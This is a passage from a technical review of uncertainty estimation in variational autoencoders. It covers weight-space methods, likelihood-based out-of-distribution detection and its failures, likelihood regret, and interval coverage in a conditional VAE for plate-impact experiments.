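Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, build the correlations into the distribution. At the current weights, they divide all possible small weight changes into those that leave the loss on every training example unchanged and those that don't. They then give each group a single standard deviation:

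θ = θ̂ + σ_ker ε_ker + σ_im ε_im

Here θ̂ is the mean of the weights, ε_ker is the part of a random Gaussian vector that leaves the training losses unchanged, and ε_im is the remainder. The standard deviation for ε_ker controls uncertainty away from the training data, and the one for ε_im controls uncertainty on it. The distribution has only these two parameters besides its mean, but it can represent correlations between all the weights.

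To a first approximation, the training data can't directly determine σ_ker, because changes of this kind don't affect the training loss. Fadel and colleagues tie it to the width of the prior over the weights. They also multiply the KL term for the weights by a small factor, between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ in their search over settings for image classifiers. The method can show where networks with similar training loss can give different outputs, but the size of those differences still depends on the prior and on tuning.

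In classification tests, VIKING reduced the calibration error of a single network from 0.055 to 0.028 on SVHN and from 0.075 to 0.041 on CIFAR-10. An ensemble of five networks had errors of 0.051 and 0.064, but it was more accurate than VIKING, with 91.9% against 87.7% on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, however, VIKING's calibration error was 0.075, while a sampling method similar to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reached 0.026.

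Fadel and colleagues also applied VIKING to the decoder of a VAE that they had already trained on faces. They sampled 32 decoders and measured how much the decoded pixels varied between them. The pixels varied mostly in facial features and outlines. With IVON, a method that gives each weight its own independent variance, the variation also spread over the background.

They then decoded 16,000 latent values from the standard normal prior and others from a Gaussian with twice the variance. Disagreement between VIKING's decoders clearly separated the two groups, but disagreement between IVON's did not. This is good evidence that VIKING can detect unusual latent values, but the experiment didn't test unfamiliar images.

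The extra computation comes from finding the harmless weight changes. Each sample requires several additional backward passes through the network, and Fadel and colleagues used ten iterations of the solver that finds these changes.

### Five methods under increasing shifts

Ebert and colleagues compared weight uncertainty with other methods on simulated fluid flow. Their autoencoder compresses the velocities in a small box of fluid. It isn't a VAE, but a VAE's encoder and decoder face the same extrapolation problem. The training data came from the swirling flow behind a cylinder. Three other datasets were meant to be progressively less familiar:

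- the same flow in a region far from the training boxes, where the swirls are weaker
- Couette flow, in which the velocity changes steadily between two plates
- random numbers in a similar range, with no physical meaning

The methods tested included an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation, a Gaussian process based on distances between codes, and evidential learning, in which the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its predicted mean and variance. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each dataset.

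| Method | Distant region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Laplace | 0.485 | near 0 | 0.683 |

An AUROC near zero means that the Laplace uncertainty was almost always lower for Couette flow than for familiar flow. A user who relied on it would trust the model more in the unfamiliar case. But this Laplace approximation used a distribution over at most 30 weights in the last layer, so the result is only weak evidence against the Laplacian autoencoder. Similarly, the dropout rate of 0.001 produced little variation to measure.

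The Gaussian process's scores are probably too favourable because Ebert and colleagues chose the kernel settings that most clearly separated familiar from unfamiliar data. A user who doesn't know what shift to expect can't choose settings this way. The method also rated Couette flow as less familiar than random noise, although Couette flow is simple and a model might still predict it well.

They then added a recurrent network, which predicts the next code from earlier ones, and tested the three best methods again.

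| Method | Distant region | Couette flow | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.541 | 0.574 | 0.720 |
| Gaussian process | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential | 0.988 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

The ensemble's detection fell from nearly perfect to little better than chance in the distant region. Ebert and colleagues attribute this to misaligned latent spaces. They had trained all the recurrent networks on the codes of one autoencoder and then combined them with different autoencoders, so the networks can also disagree about familiar flows, for reasons unrelated to missing training data. Training each recurrent network with its own autoencoder would probably help.

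### An encoder with four outputs per latent variable

Evidential learning is attractive because it needs only one network and one pass. In ELVAE, published in August 2026, Wang applies it to a VAE's encoder. For each latent variable, the encoder outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a distribution over the mean and variance of z. The variance of z then splits into two parts:

uncertainty about the mean = β / (ν(α − 1))

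average variance around the mean = β / (α − 1)

Wang calls the uncertainty about the mean epistemic. The ratio of the epistemic part to the other part is 1/ν.

Reconstruction can't determine this split. After averaging over the possible means and variances, z follows a Student's t distribution that depends only on γ, α and

c = β(1 + 1/ν)

For example, with γ = 0 and α = 3, the settings ν = 1, β = 1 and ν = 3, β = 1.5 both give c = 2. The decoder receives latent samples from the same distribution, with total variance 1, so the expected reconstruction error is the same. But the epistemic part of the variance is 0.50 under the first setting and 0.25 under the second.

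The KL term in the training objective does distinguish between the two settings. It compares all four outputs with a fixed prior, and for any γ, α and c there is one best value of ν, which is 1 in the example. The split therefore follows from the prior and the three quantities that reconstruction can determine, and adds no independent information about the image.

This could be a problem for unfamiliar inputs. If γ rises from 0 to 3 while α and c stay the same, Wang's formula raises the best ν from 1 to about 12, and the epistemic part falls from 0.50 to 0.08. An image whose code lies far from the centre of the prior would then get less epistemic uncertainty than one near the centre, unless its total variance was also higher. A trained encoder may not follow the formula exactly, but in a small experiment on handwritten digits, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the theoretical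 ones.

Wang's perturbation tests showed that the epistemic part ranks images by their sensitivity to shifts of the code, but the ratio 1/ν ranks them better. When every MNIST code received random perturbations of the same expected size in all directions, the fifth of images with the highest 1/ν changed class 1.69 times as often as the fifth with the lowest (95% interval 1.45 to 1.97). The corresponding figure was 1.42 for the epistemic part and 0.76 for the average variance around the mean, so images with the highest average variance changed class less often than those with the lowest.

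To see whether the score also reflects reconstruction quality, Wang decoded the unperturbed codes and counted how often a classifier misclassified the results. The table compares the error rates for the highest- and lowest-scoring fifths of images.

| Score | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ELVAE epistemic uncertainty | 1.29 | 0.81 |
| ELVAE reconstruction error | 2.83 | 2.43 |
| Posterior variance of an ordinary VAE | 1.60 | 1.21 |

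On Fashion-MNIST, the images with the most epistemic uncertainty had fewer errors than those with the least. The posterior variance of an ordinary VAE predicted errors better than epistemic uncertainty did on both datasets, and reconstruction error predicted them better than either.

These tests used held-out images from the datasets the models trained on. For other inputs, ELVAE has the same weakness as σ, because its epistemic uncertainty also comes from a single encoder with fixed weights. Sampling several ELVAE encoders could show whether they agree on the four outputs for inputs outside the training data.

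## Whether the model's likelihood identifies unfamiliar inputs

A VAE also estimates log p(x), the log-likelihood of a whole image, which might reveal unfamiliar inputs even where σ does not. A probability density must integrate to one, so raising it around the training images lowers it elsewhere. A user could then reject images whose likelihood falls below a threshold.

### House numbers and photographs

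Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this rule can fail badly. They trained Glow, a flow-based model that computes p(x) exactly, on the photographs of CIFAR-10, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension:

−log p(x) / (d log 2)

Here d is the number of pixel values, and a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Held-out photographs averaged 3.46 bits per pixel value, while house numbers from SVHN averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 pixel values, the average house number had a log-likelihood about 2,300 nats higher than the average photograph's. Nalisnick and colleagues saw the same reversal in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which models an image pixel by pixel. Models trained on clothing from Fashion-MNIST also assigned higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to clothing.

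The effect ran in only one direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs. Averaging the likelihoods of five models barely changed the result. When the model was trained on photographs, house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training, so early stopping would not have helped.

Rejecting images with high likelihoods instead of low ones doesn't work either. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) reports how well low likelihood identifies unfamiliar images for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.193 for house numbers, far worse than guessing, and 1 for random noise. A user who rejected images with high likelihoods would therefore catch most house numbers but accept all the noise.

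### Why unfamiliar images can score highly

#### Low pixel variance

Nalisnick and colleagues approximate log p(x) by a quadratic around a mean image that both datasets share. The difference in average log-likelihood, unfamiliar minus familiar, is then

½ tr[ H (Σ_unfamiliar − Σ_familiar) ]

where the Σs are the covariances of the two datasets, H contains the second derivatives of log p(x), and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The density curves downwards around its peak, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher likelihood.

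In the one-pixel linear model, x has variance 5 and H is −1/5. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 1 would have a log-likelihood 0.4 nats higher on average, or about 1,200 nats higher over 3,072 independent pixels, even though the model's density is exactly right. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN's pixel variance is 11 to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Moving the pixels of either dataset towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, as this account predicts.

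The account also explains why images of a single colour had the highest likelihood under Glow, but it requires the mean of the images to match that of the training data. The VAE that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 gave constant images a higher likelihood than photographs (2.49 bits against 4.12), but their VAE for clothing gave constant images a lower likelihood than clothing (4.21 bits against 3.20). Clothing pictures have mostly black backgrounds, so a uniform bright image is probably too far from their mean for its low variance to compensate.

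#### Shared low-level features

Unfamiliar images may also consist of familiar parts. Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained one VAE on clothing and another on digits, then gave both the same images, in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*. The features in the early layers of the two encoders correlated strongly, and the correlation fell in later layers. If edges and strokes account for most of the likelihood, the clothing model can assign a high likelihood to a digit that doesn't look like clothing. Havtorn and colleagues regard this as expected and even desirable behaviour in a density model. This explanation is compatible with the variance account, since simple images need only a few of the features that a model learns from a varied training set.

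#### Density and typicality

A region of high density can contain almost no data if its volume is tiny, like the region around the origin under a high-dimensional standard normal. Similarly, a very plain image might have a high density but almost never occur. A typicality test therefore flags inputs whose likelihood is either too high or too low.

A test that flags inputs whose likelihood is far from the average for training data is unreliable on single images. Xiao and colleagues' VAE gave images of house numbers an average of 3.63 bits, 0.49 below the average for photographs. If the figure for individual photographs had a standard deviation of 0.8, a typical house number would be only 0.6 standard deviations from the average photograph, but the mean of 100 house numbers would be about six standard errors away. Havtorn and colleagues object that a batch test requires all the images in a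 batch to come from the same source.

Typicality also depends on which property one measures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the same high-dimensional normal distribution. The origin is highly atypical in its distance from the centre, which is zero, but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly every draw. One could use the density to justify measuring distance, but the density depends on how the data are stored. If a file stores the square root y of each brightness x, the density of y is 2y times the density of x. For two uniform 784-pixel images, one with x = 0.64 and the other with x = 0.04, this change alone shifts the difference in log-density by 1,087 nats.

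#### A wrong density estimate

The fitted density may be too high in places without data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute this partly to the prior's single peak. A smooth, invertible map cannot split one connected cluster into two, so it leaves a region of high density between separate clusters of data. They trained a flow-based model on two such clusters in two dimensions and tested it on points halfway between them. The average log-likelihood was −3.25 for the training distribution and −4.87 for the halfway points. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the halfway points fell to −40.11.

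Separate clusters cannot be the whole cause, because digits still had relatively high likelihoods when Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a VAE on sneakers alone. A more accurate density can even make detection worse. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the correct density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Scoring by a density with the wrong mean, −10, gives 0.921, because that density falls steadily from the familiar values towards the unfamiliar ones.

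### Likelihood regret

Refitting the posterior to a single image can repair an encoder's error, and Xiao and colleagues use the size of the improvement as a warning:

likelihood regret = ELBO(refitted posterior) − ELBO(encoder's posterior)

This is the amortisation gap for that image, if the refitting succeeds. The computation has three steps:

1. Estimate log p(x) using latent samples from the encoder's posterior.
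2. Refit the posterior by adjusting the encoder's weights, or only μ and σ.
3. Estimate log p(x) again with the refitted posterior and subtract the first estimate.

Xiao and colleagues compared regret with two scores that others had designed to correct the likelihood. The complexity score is the number of bits the image needs under the model, minus its size as a compressed PNG file. The background ratio is the image's log-likelihood under the model, minus its log-likelihood under a second model trained on randomly perturbed images. The table gives AUROCs for VAEs, with regret computed by refitting the encoder's weights.

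| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Regret | Complexity score | Background ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.201 | 0.988 | 0.946 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 |
| CIFAR-10 | Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1 |
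| CIFAR-10 | Constant images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.470 |

Regret was the only corrected score without a severe failure, but it was weak on faces and scenes, whose textures resemble CIFAR-10's. The complexity score relies on the model's likelihood falling as fast as an image becomes harder to compress. The VAE needed only 1.86 more bits per dimension for noise than for photographs, compared with 5.33 more for Glow, and the increase in PNG file size outweighed the VAE's increase. The background ratio relies on the main model capturing details that random perturbations destroy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the VAE's bottleneck reduces the difference between the main and background models.

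Regret must be computed by refitting only the posterior. When Xiao and colleagues also refitted the decoder, the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.195, because a flexible enough model can adapt to any single image. Unlike posterior widths, regret was insensitive to the KL weight β, and the AUROC for house numbers stayed between 0.835 and 0.873 for β between 0.1 and 10.

Likelihood regret relies on the encoder making larger errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. A linear VAE at its optimum makes no such errors, since its encoder gives the exact posterior for every input, so the regret in the one-pixel model is zero even for x = 20. When an encoder overfits, regret also rises for familiar test images, and Xiao and colleagues saw slightly worse detection in large VAEs trained on CIFAR-10.

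### Likelihood ratios in hierarchical VAEs

A hierarchical VAE has several layers of latent variables. To generate an image, it draws the top layer z_L from a prior, draws each lower layer from a distribution that depends on the layer above, and decodes the bottom layer z₁. The lower layers tend to represent edges and textures, while the higher layers tend to represent the kind of object.

Havtorn and colleagues compare two lower bounds on log p(x). The ordinary ELBO takes every layer from the encoder. The second bound, ELBO_{>k}, takes only the layers above k from the encoder and draws the lowest k from the model's own distribution given those above. The score is

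LLR_{>k} = ELBO − ELBO_{>k}

Each bound equals log p(x) minus the divergence of its latent distribution from the exact posterior. Subtracting one bound from the other cancels log p(x), which causes the anomaly. The resulting score measures how much worse the model explains the input when it has to generate the details from the high-level content.

The average figures for a clothing model with three layers show how this works, with k = 1:

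| Images | Bits per dimension, all layers from the encoder | Bits per dimension, lowest layer from the model | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.420 | 0.476 | 30 |
| MNIST | 0.317 | 0.601 | 154 |

The model initially assigns digits a higher likelihood than clothing, but the likelihood of digits falls much more when the encoder no longer supplies the details. When Havtorn and colleagues decoded digits from the higher layers alone, the reconstructions looked increasingly like clothing.

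The AUROC rose from 0.268 for the ELBO to 0.964 for the ratio, and to 0.984 when the first bound was tightened with 250 weighted samples. For images of house numbers scored by a model trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio's AUROC was 0.811 with a four-layer model and 0.891 with a more elaborate ten-layer model, close to the 0.875 for regret. The ratio needs no optimisation for each image, so it can be computed quickly for large batches.

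These results may be slightly optimistic because Havtorn and colleagues reported them for the k that best separated each pair of datasets, and choosing that k requires having the unfamiliar images. For practical use, they propose the k at which a new image's score differs most from those of familiar test images. They also state that the score's main assumption is that unfamiliar images differ from familiar ones in high-level content. The score would probably miss a camera fault that changed only the fine texture of ordinary photographs.

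### Replacing the single-peaked prior

A mixture prior can lower the likelihood of unfamiliar images directly. Kamoi and Kobayashi fix the prior's components before training and assign each image to one of them, using class labels or a clustering algorithm. In one experiment, they trained a VAE on the Fashion-MNIST trousers and sneakers, using a prior with two Gaussian components of variance 1, centred at −75 and 75 along one latent dimension.

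The average log-likelihood of MNIST digits was −1,648 nats with a standard normal prior and −2,822 with the mixture. The drop is this large because a latent code halfway between the mixture's components has a log density about 2,800 nats below either peak. Moving the components apart had little effect on the likelihood of held-out clothing, whose codes stay close to the peaks.

Gaussian components had to be very far apart. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a distribution with lighter tails, whose log density falls with the fourth power of distance, and it worked at much smaller separations. Heavier tails would require larger separations, because they give more probability to codes far from the peaks.

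The method assumes that familiar data form compact, well-separated clusters and that the encoder places unfamiliar images between them. It would not penalize an image of a shoe whose code lands among the codes for 4s. CIFAR-10 images mostly don't form such clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi found even a single class too varied, so they split two classes into four clusters each and trained on one cluster from each class. House numbers then became less likely under the VAE, but the effect on Glow was limited.

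This prior improves detection without making posteriors more informative about errors. It has the same curvature near either peak as a standard normal prior, so it gives the same posterior width for the same decoder slope and noise.

### Training on examples of unfamiliar data

Some methods show the model what unfamiliar inputs might look like. Ran, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Samples via Variational Auto-encoder with Reliable Uncertainty Estimation*, make such examples by adding Gaussian noise to training images. For each noisy copy, the encoder has a target distribution with the same mean as for the clean image and a variance that the user chooses. Training adds a penalty for departing from that target:

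loss = −ELBO(clean image) + γ KL( q(z|noisy image) ‖ target )

Here γ sets the weight of the penalty. Ran and colleagues use this KL divergence instead of the likelihood to detect unfamiliar images, and report better detection than with standard VAEs. The method trains σ to rise on noisy images, but the chosen target determines how much it rises. Noise also makes an image more complex, whereas the original anomaly concerns images that are simpler than the training data. Detecting house numbers therefore depends on the encoder generalising from noisy images to simpler ones.

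Li and colleagues tested that kind of generalisation in a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, with a third class for everything else. Their examples of the third class were cups and skyscrapers. The classifier could then recognise bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. This suggests that examples help most when the user already knows roughly which inputs will cause errors.

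### The 2025 criticisms

Reconstruction error is a common alternative to likelihood. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that it can be zero arbitrarily far from the training data. An optimal linear autoencoder projects each input onto the leading principal components, so it perfectly reconstructs any linear combination of them. For example, if the training data are pairs of equal pixels between 0 and 1, such an autoencoder with one latent variable also reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly.

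Bouman and Heskes found a similar failure in a convolutional autoencoder with two latent variables, trained on the digits 4, 5 and 7. Decoding the point (−4.2, −5.2), outside the region of the training codes, gave an image that resembled none of these digits. The autoencoder reconstructed this image with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. Whether regions that produce such images appeared depended on the random initialisation and the choice of digits, and the regions sometimes vanished from one pass through the training data to the next. A user who has only normal data cannot tell whether a trained model contains them. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the latent space for such images before relying on an autoencoder.

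These experiments used ordinary autoencoders, and the proof does not carry over to a VAE's full likelihood. In the one-pixel linear VAE, the log density at x = 20 is 40 nats below its peak, so the likelihood identifies x = 20 as unfamiliar. For image VAEs, this penalty on unfamiliar inputs is weak. Under a standard normal prior, a code at (−4.2, −5.2) would have a log density only 22 nats below the peak. In Xiao and colleagues' clothing VAE, the average digit had a log-likelihood about 550 nats higher than the average item of clothing. Their VAEs also reconstructed unfamiliar images well.

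Li and colleagues make a more general objection. Although most of their paper concerns classifiers, they argue that generative models estimate the wrong quantity too. By Bayes' rule,

p(unfamiliar | x) ∝ p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x)

The model gives only p(x), which can't determine the ratio between the densities of familiar and unfamiliar data without some assumption about the unfamiliar data. Changing how the pixels are stored also changes p(x) but not the ratio. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that captures every breed would make a typical dog about 100 times less likely than a typical cat, but this difference doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs such as aeroplanes.

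In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a mixture of Gaussians to model the features that an image classifier extracts from ImageNet photographs. As they replaced the mixture's fitted covariance with a cruder one, the likelihood of familiar data fell, but detection of unfamiliar inputs steadily improved. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its training loss to score images, detected pictures of textures very poorly but photographs of plants and animals reasonably well.

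They also argue against using uncertainty about the weights to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it shrinks as familiar data accumulate, even though those inputs remain unfamiliar. In their test, a Bayesian last layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew. A flexible decoder may behave differently, because some changes to its weights affect its output only away from the training data.

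Earlier work on ratio scores partly answers the general objection. The complexity score and the background ratio each have an explicit model of unfamiliar data in the numerator. The complexity score uses a compressor, and the background ratio uses a model of perturbed images. The table shows how these scores fail when that model is a poor guess or when the VAE's own likelihood responds too weakly. Havtorn and colleagues avoid modelling unfamiliar images but still assume that these differ from the training images in high-level content. The objection therefore rules out a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar input, but not one for a specified kind of change.

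### Ranking inputs is different from giving a correct interval

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or taking its logarithm leaves it unchanged. It therefore can't show whether a score has the right size. Using the scores to flag unfamiliar images also requires a threshold. At the threshold where Havtorn and colleagues' ten-layer model caught 80% of house numbers, it also flagged 17% of familiar photographs. If one image in 100 were a house number, fewer than 5% of the flagged images would be house numbers.

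Even a perfect ranking would give no information about the value of a latent variable. In the one-pixel model, the real slope drops from 2 to 1 beyond z = 3. For positive x, the model's likelihood falls as x grows, so a likelihood threshold is also a threshold on x. Ignoring noise, a detector that flags every x above 6.5 raises no false alarms, because all of these inputs come from beyond z = 3, where the decoder is wrong.

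The true latent value for such an x is x − 3, while the model's 95% interval is 0.4x ± 0.88. At x = 7, the true value is 4 and the interval runs from 1.92 to 3.68. The gap widens as x grows. All of the detector's flags are correct, but the model's interval misses the true value for every flagged input.

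## Measured coverage of intervals inside and outside the training range

Measuring coverage requires true values, and the latent variables of a VAE trained on real images have none that anyone can look up.

### Finding a true value to compare with

In *A Partially Supervised Latent-Space Variational Autoencoder for Generating Neutron Star Equations*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained VAEs on equations of state for neutron stars, which relate the pressure of a star's matter to its density, and left one latent variable free. In every training run, this variable mainly affected the matter at low density. But larger values gave light stars larger radii in some networks and smaller radii in others, although the networks reconstructed the equations about equally well. For the same equation of state, two networks could therefore give intervals of 0.6 to 1.0 and −1.0 to −0.6, and both could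 be correct.

An interval can therefore be tested only if it describes something outside the network, such as a factor used to generate simulated data, a physical parameter that a laboratory can measure separately, or the pixels in the hidden half of a digit image.

Translating a latent interval into one of these quantities introduces a further error. Suppose a digit's slant in degrees is 20z plus a remainder that depends on other latent variables and has a standard deviation of 5. If the posterior for z is correct and has a standard deviation of 0.1, multiplying by 20 and ignoring the remainder gives a 95% interval of ±3.9 degrees. The slant actually varies around the centre of that interval with a standard deviation of √(2² + 5²) = 5.4 degrees, so the interval contains it only 53% of the time.

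### Conditional VAEs

A conditional VAE needs no translation, because it generates the physical parameters themselves. Let y be the parameters and x an image that depends on them. The model learns p(y|x), and its training objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability:

log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[ log p(y|z, x) ] − KL( q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z) )

During training, the encoder receives the image and the true parameters y and outputs a distribution over z. The decoder receives the image and a sample of z and predicts y. For a new image, the true parameters are unknown, so the user skips the encoder, draws many values of z from the prior and decodes each one together with the image. The decoded values approximate the posterior over y.

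In the one-pixel model, if y has a standard normal prior and x = 2y plus unit noise, the exact posterior has mean 0.4x and standard deviation 0.447. A conditional VAE's decoder reproduces this posterior if it computes 0.4x + 0.447z, and for x = 2 its 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 1.68. The interval's width depends on how strongly the decoder responds to z, not on the encoder's σ, so good coverage in a conditional VAE is not evidence that the posterior widths of an ordinary VAE are right.

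Posterior collapse also has the opposite effect in a conditional VAE. A collapsed latent variable in an ordinary VAE has width 1, but when a conditional VAE's decoder ignores z, every draw from the prior gives the same output parameters for a given input, so the only spread left is the decoder's noise.

Unlike an ordinary VAE, which never receives true values of z, this model is trained on simulated pairs of images x and their true parameters y. Training favors giving high probability to the true parameters, and over many pairs the best possible p(y|x) is the exact posterior. The model's intervals should therefore have correct coverage on images like those in training, but this argument doesn't extend to other images.

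### What coverage cannot detect

An interval can have correct coverage even if it doesn't depend on the image. If a parameter is uniformly distributed between 1.9 and 2.2 in the simulations, the interval from 1.975 to 2.125 contains it half the time. A network that outputs this interval for every image therefore has correct coverage at the 50% level, and one that always outputs the full prior distribution has correct coverage at every level.

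Correct coverage also does not imply a correct model. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a method can have correct coverage even when the model cannot represent the true distribution. They recommend also using proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true distribution. These rules therefore reward narrow intervals as well as calibrated ones.

One such rule is the Winkler score, which Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) use to rank methods in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus, if the true value lies outside the interval, 40 times its distance from the nearer end. Lower scores are better. The table applies the score to the one-pixel model.

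| 95% interval | Coverage | Width | Expected Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prior, ignoring x | 95% | 3.92 | 4.68 |
| From the exact posterior | 95% | 1.75 | 2.09 |

Coverage can't separate the two intervals, but the score of the informative one is less than half as high.

### Coverage in the plate-impact study

Bell, Serino and colleagues (2025), in *Learning robust parameter inference and density reconstruction in flyer plate impact experiments*, measured the coverage of a conditional VAE on data similar to its training data. They wanted to infer the properties of porous aluminium from X-ray images of it under impact. In the simulated experiment, a steel plate strikes an aluminium sample inside a steel case. The aluminium has nine unknown parameters, some from its equation of state and the rest describing how its pores close under pressure.

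They drew 10,000 sets of parameters, drawing each parameter uniformly from a fixed range, and simulated the impact for each. They used 8,000 sets for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The X-ray images included simulated blur, scattered radiation and photon noise.

The network receives two radiographs for each set of parameters, one from an impact at 500 metres per second and one from an impact at 5 kilometres per second, and it needs both. When Bell and colleagues trained a network on the exact density after the fast impact alone, its estimates of two of the pore parameters had almost no correlation with the true values (0.03 for each). A fast impact leaves the aluminium either fully compacted or nearly untouched, so the image contains little information about the stages in between. Adding the slow impact raised these correlations to 1.00 and 0.98.

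The conditional VAE has 64 latent variables. Bell and colleagues trained it as a σ-VAE, so they didn't have to choose β. For each test case they drew samples from the posterior, computed intervals at several levels for each parameter, and counted how often the intervals contained the true value.

Overall coverage was very close to the stated levels, and most individual parameters were also well calibrated. The two exceptions were ρ_p, the initial density of the porous aluminium, and P_e, the highest pressure at which its deformation is still reversible. The 50% intervals covered the true value in about 30% of cases for ρ_p and about 70% for P_e. The paper prints P_e next to both figures, but the 30% must be for ρ_p because the preceding sentence describes the network as overconfident about ρ_p and underconfident about P_e.

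With 1,000 test cases, chance moves coverage at this level by only 1.6 percentage points, so both deviations are real. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, the intervals are a little over half the correct width for ρ_p and about 1.5 times the correct width for P_e. A nominal 95% interval for ρ_p would then contain the true value about 74% of the time.

The overall coverage looks good partly because it pools all nine parameters, so errors in opposite directions cancel: coverages of 30% and 70% average to 50%. A user who saw only the pooled curve would not know that one parameter's intervals were much too short.

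#### A parameter that passes without being inferred

The table compares the network's average errors on noisy radiographs with those from always guessing the midpoint of the training range. The last column is calculated from the ranges that Bell and colleagues sampled.

| Parameter | Correlation with true value | Average error, network | Average error, midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ_p, initial density | 0.998 | 0.05% | 0.9% |
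| P_e, limit of reversible deformation | 0.858 | 8.5% | 18% |
| s, a constant in the equation of state | 0.474 | 0.95% | 1.1% |
| n, the exponent in the pore model | 0.188 | 3.7% | 3.7% |

The network estimates n no better than the midpoint does, yet n is among the parameters with accurate coverage. The noise hides most of the information about n, so a wide posterior close to the prior is correct, and accurate coverage is easy to achieve. The overconfident parameter, ρ_p, is one of those that the network estimates best. Its intervals are too short, but its errors are tiny.

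Coverage of 30% reveals an error in the joint posterior, because if that posterior were exact, the intervals for every single parameter would have the right coverage. Bell and colleagues are therefore too generous when they caution that the two deviations need not mean that the posterior is badly wrong, on the grounds that intervals for single parameters carry limited information about it.

However, correct intervals for single parameters don't guarantee a correct joint posterior. Suppose two parameters each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, but the network treats them as independent. The 95% interval for each parameter has the right coverage, but the interval for their difference covers only about 85%, and the one for their sum is about three times as wide as it should be. This matters in the plate-impact study because the simulator uses all nine parameters together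 to compute the density of the aluminium.

### Unfamiliar noise and an unseen equation of state

Bell and colleagues then tested the trained network on two kinds of unfamiliar data, measuring the accuracy of the reconstructed densities but not the coverage of the parameter intervals.

In the first test, Bell and colleagues gave the radiographs of all 1,000 test cases a type of noise that was absent from training, at about five times the relative level used in training. They drew ten sets of parameters from each posterior, ran each set through the simulator and compared the resulting densities with the true ones. Away from the boundaries between materials, the typical error of the averaged reconstruction rose from 0.0060 to 0.0136 grams per cubic centimetre. They still consider the reconstructions accurate.

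Their figures also allow a rough check of the spread. The squared error of individual samples is, on average, the squared error of their mean plus their variance around it. Individual reconstructions had a typical error of 0.0079 with familiar noise and 0.0146 with unfamiliar noise. Subtracting the squares gives a spread of about 0.005 in both cases. (This is approximate, because the published errors are averages over cases.)

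| Noise | Error of the averaged reconstruction | Spread of the samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.0060 | 0.005 | about 1.1 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.0136 | 0.005 | about 2.5 |

For ten samples from a calibrated posterior, the ratio should be about 1.1, and it was for the familiar radiographs. With unfamiliar noise, the error more than doubled, but the spread of the samples barely increased. A correct posterior would have widened, because noisier radiographs contain less information. The density intervals would have needed to be more than twice as wide to match the errors.

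This check concerns densities, and coverage of the parameters could be better or worse. The true parameters of all 1,000 cases were available, so parameter coverage could have been measured without new simulations.

For the second test, a single case, Bell and colleagues replaced the simulator's equation of state with one of a different mathematical form, called Sesame, and gave the network the two resulting radiographs. The reconstruction had an error of 0.053 over the whole image, compared with an average of 0.020 for familiar cases, but it was still closer to the true density than any of the 8,000 training examples. A separate network that predicts the density directly, without inferring parameters, had an error of 0.022.

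One case isn't enough to measure coverage, and here some of the parameters had no true value. The network estimates the constants of the equation of state it was trained on, and Sesame doesn't have those constants. At best, one can check whether the estimates lead to the right density. Bell and colleagues say their success is not too surprising, because the training equation should describe aluminium well at these moderate compressions.

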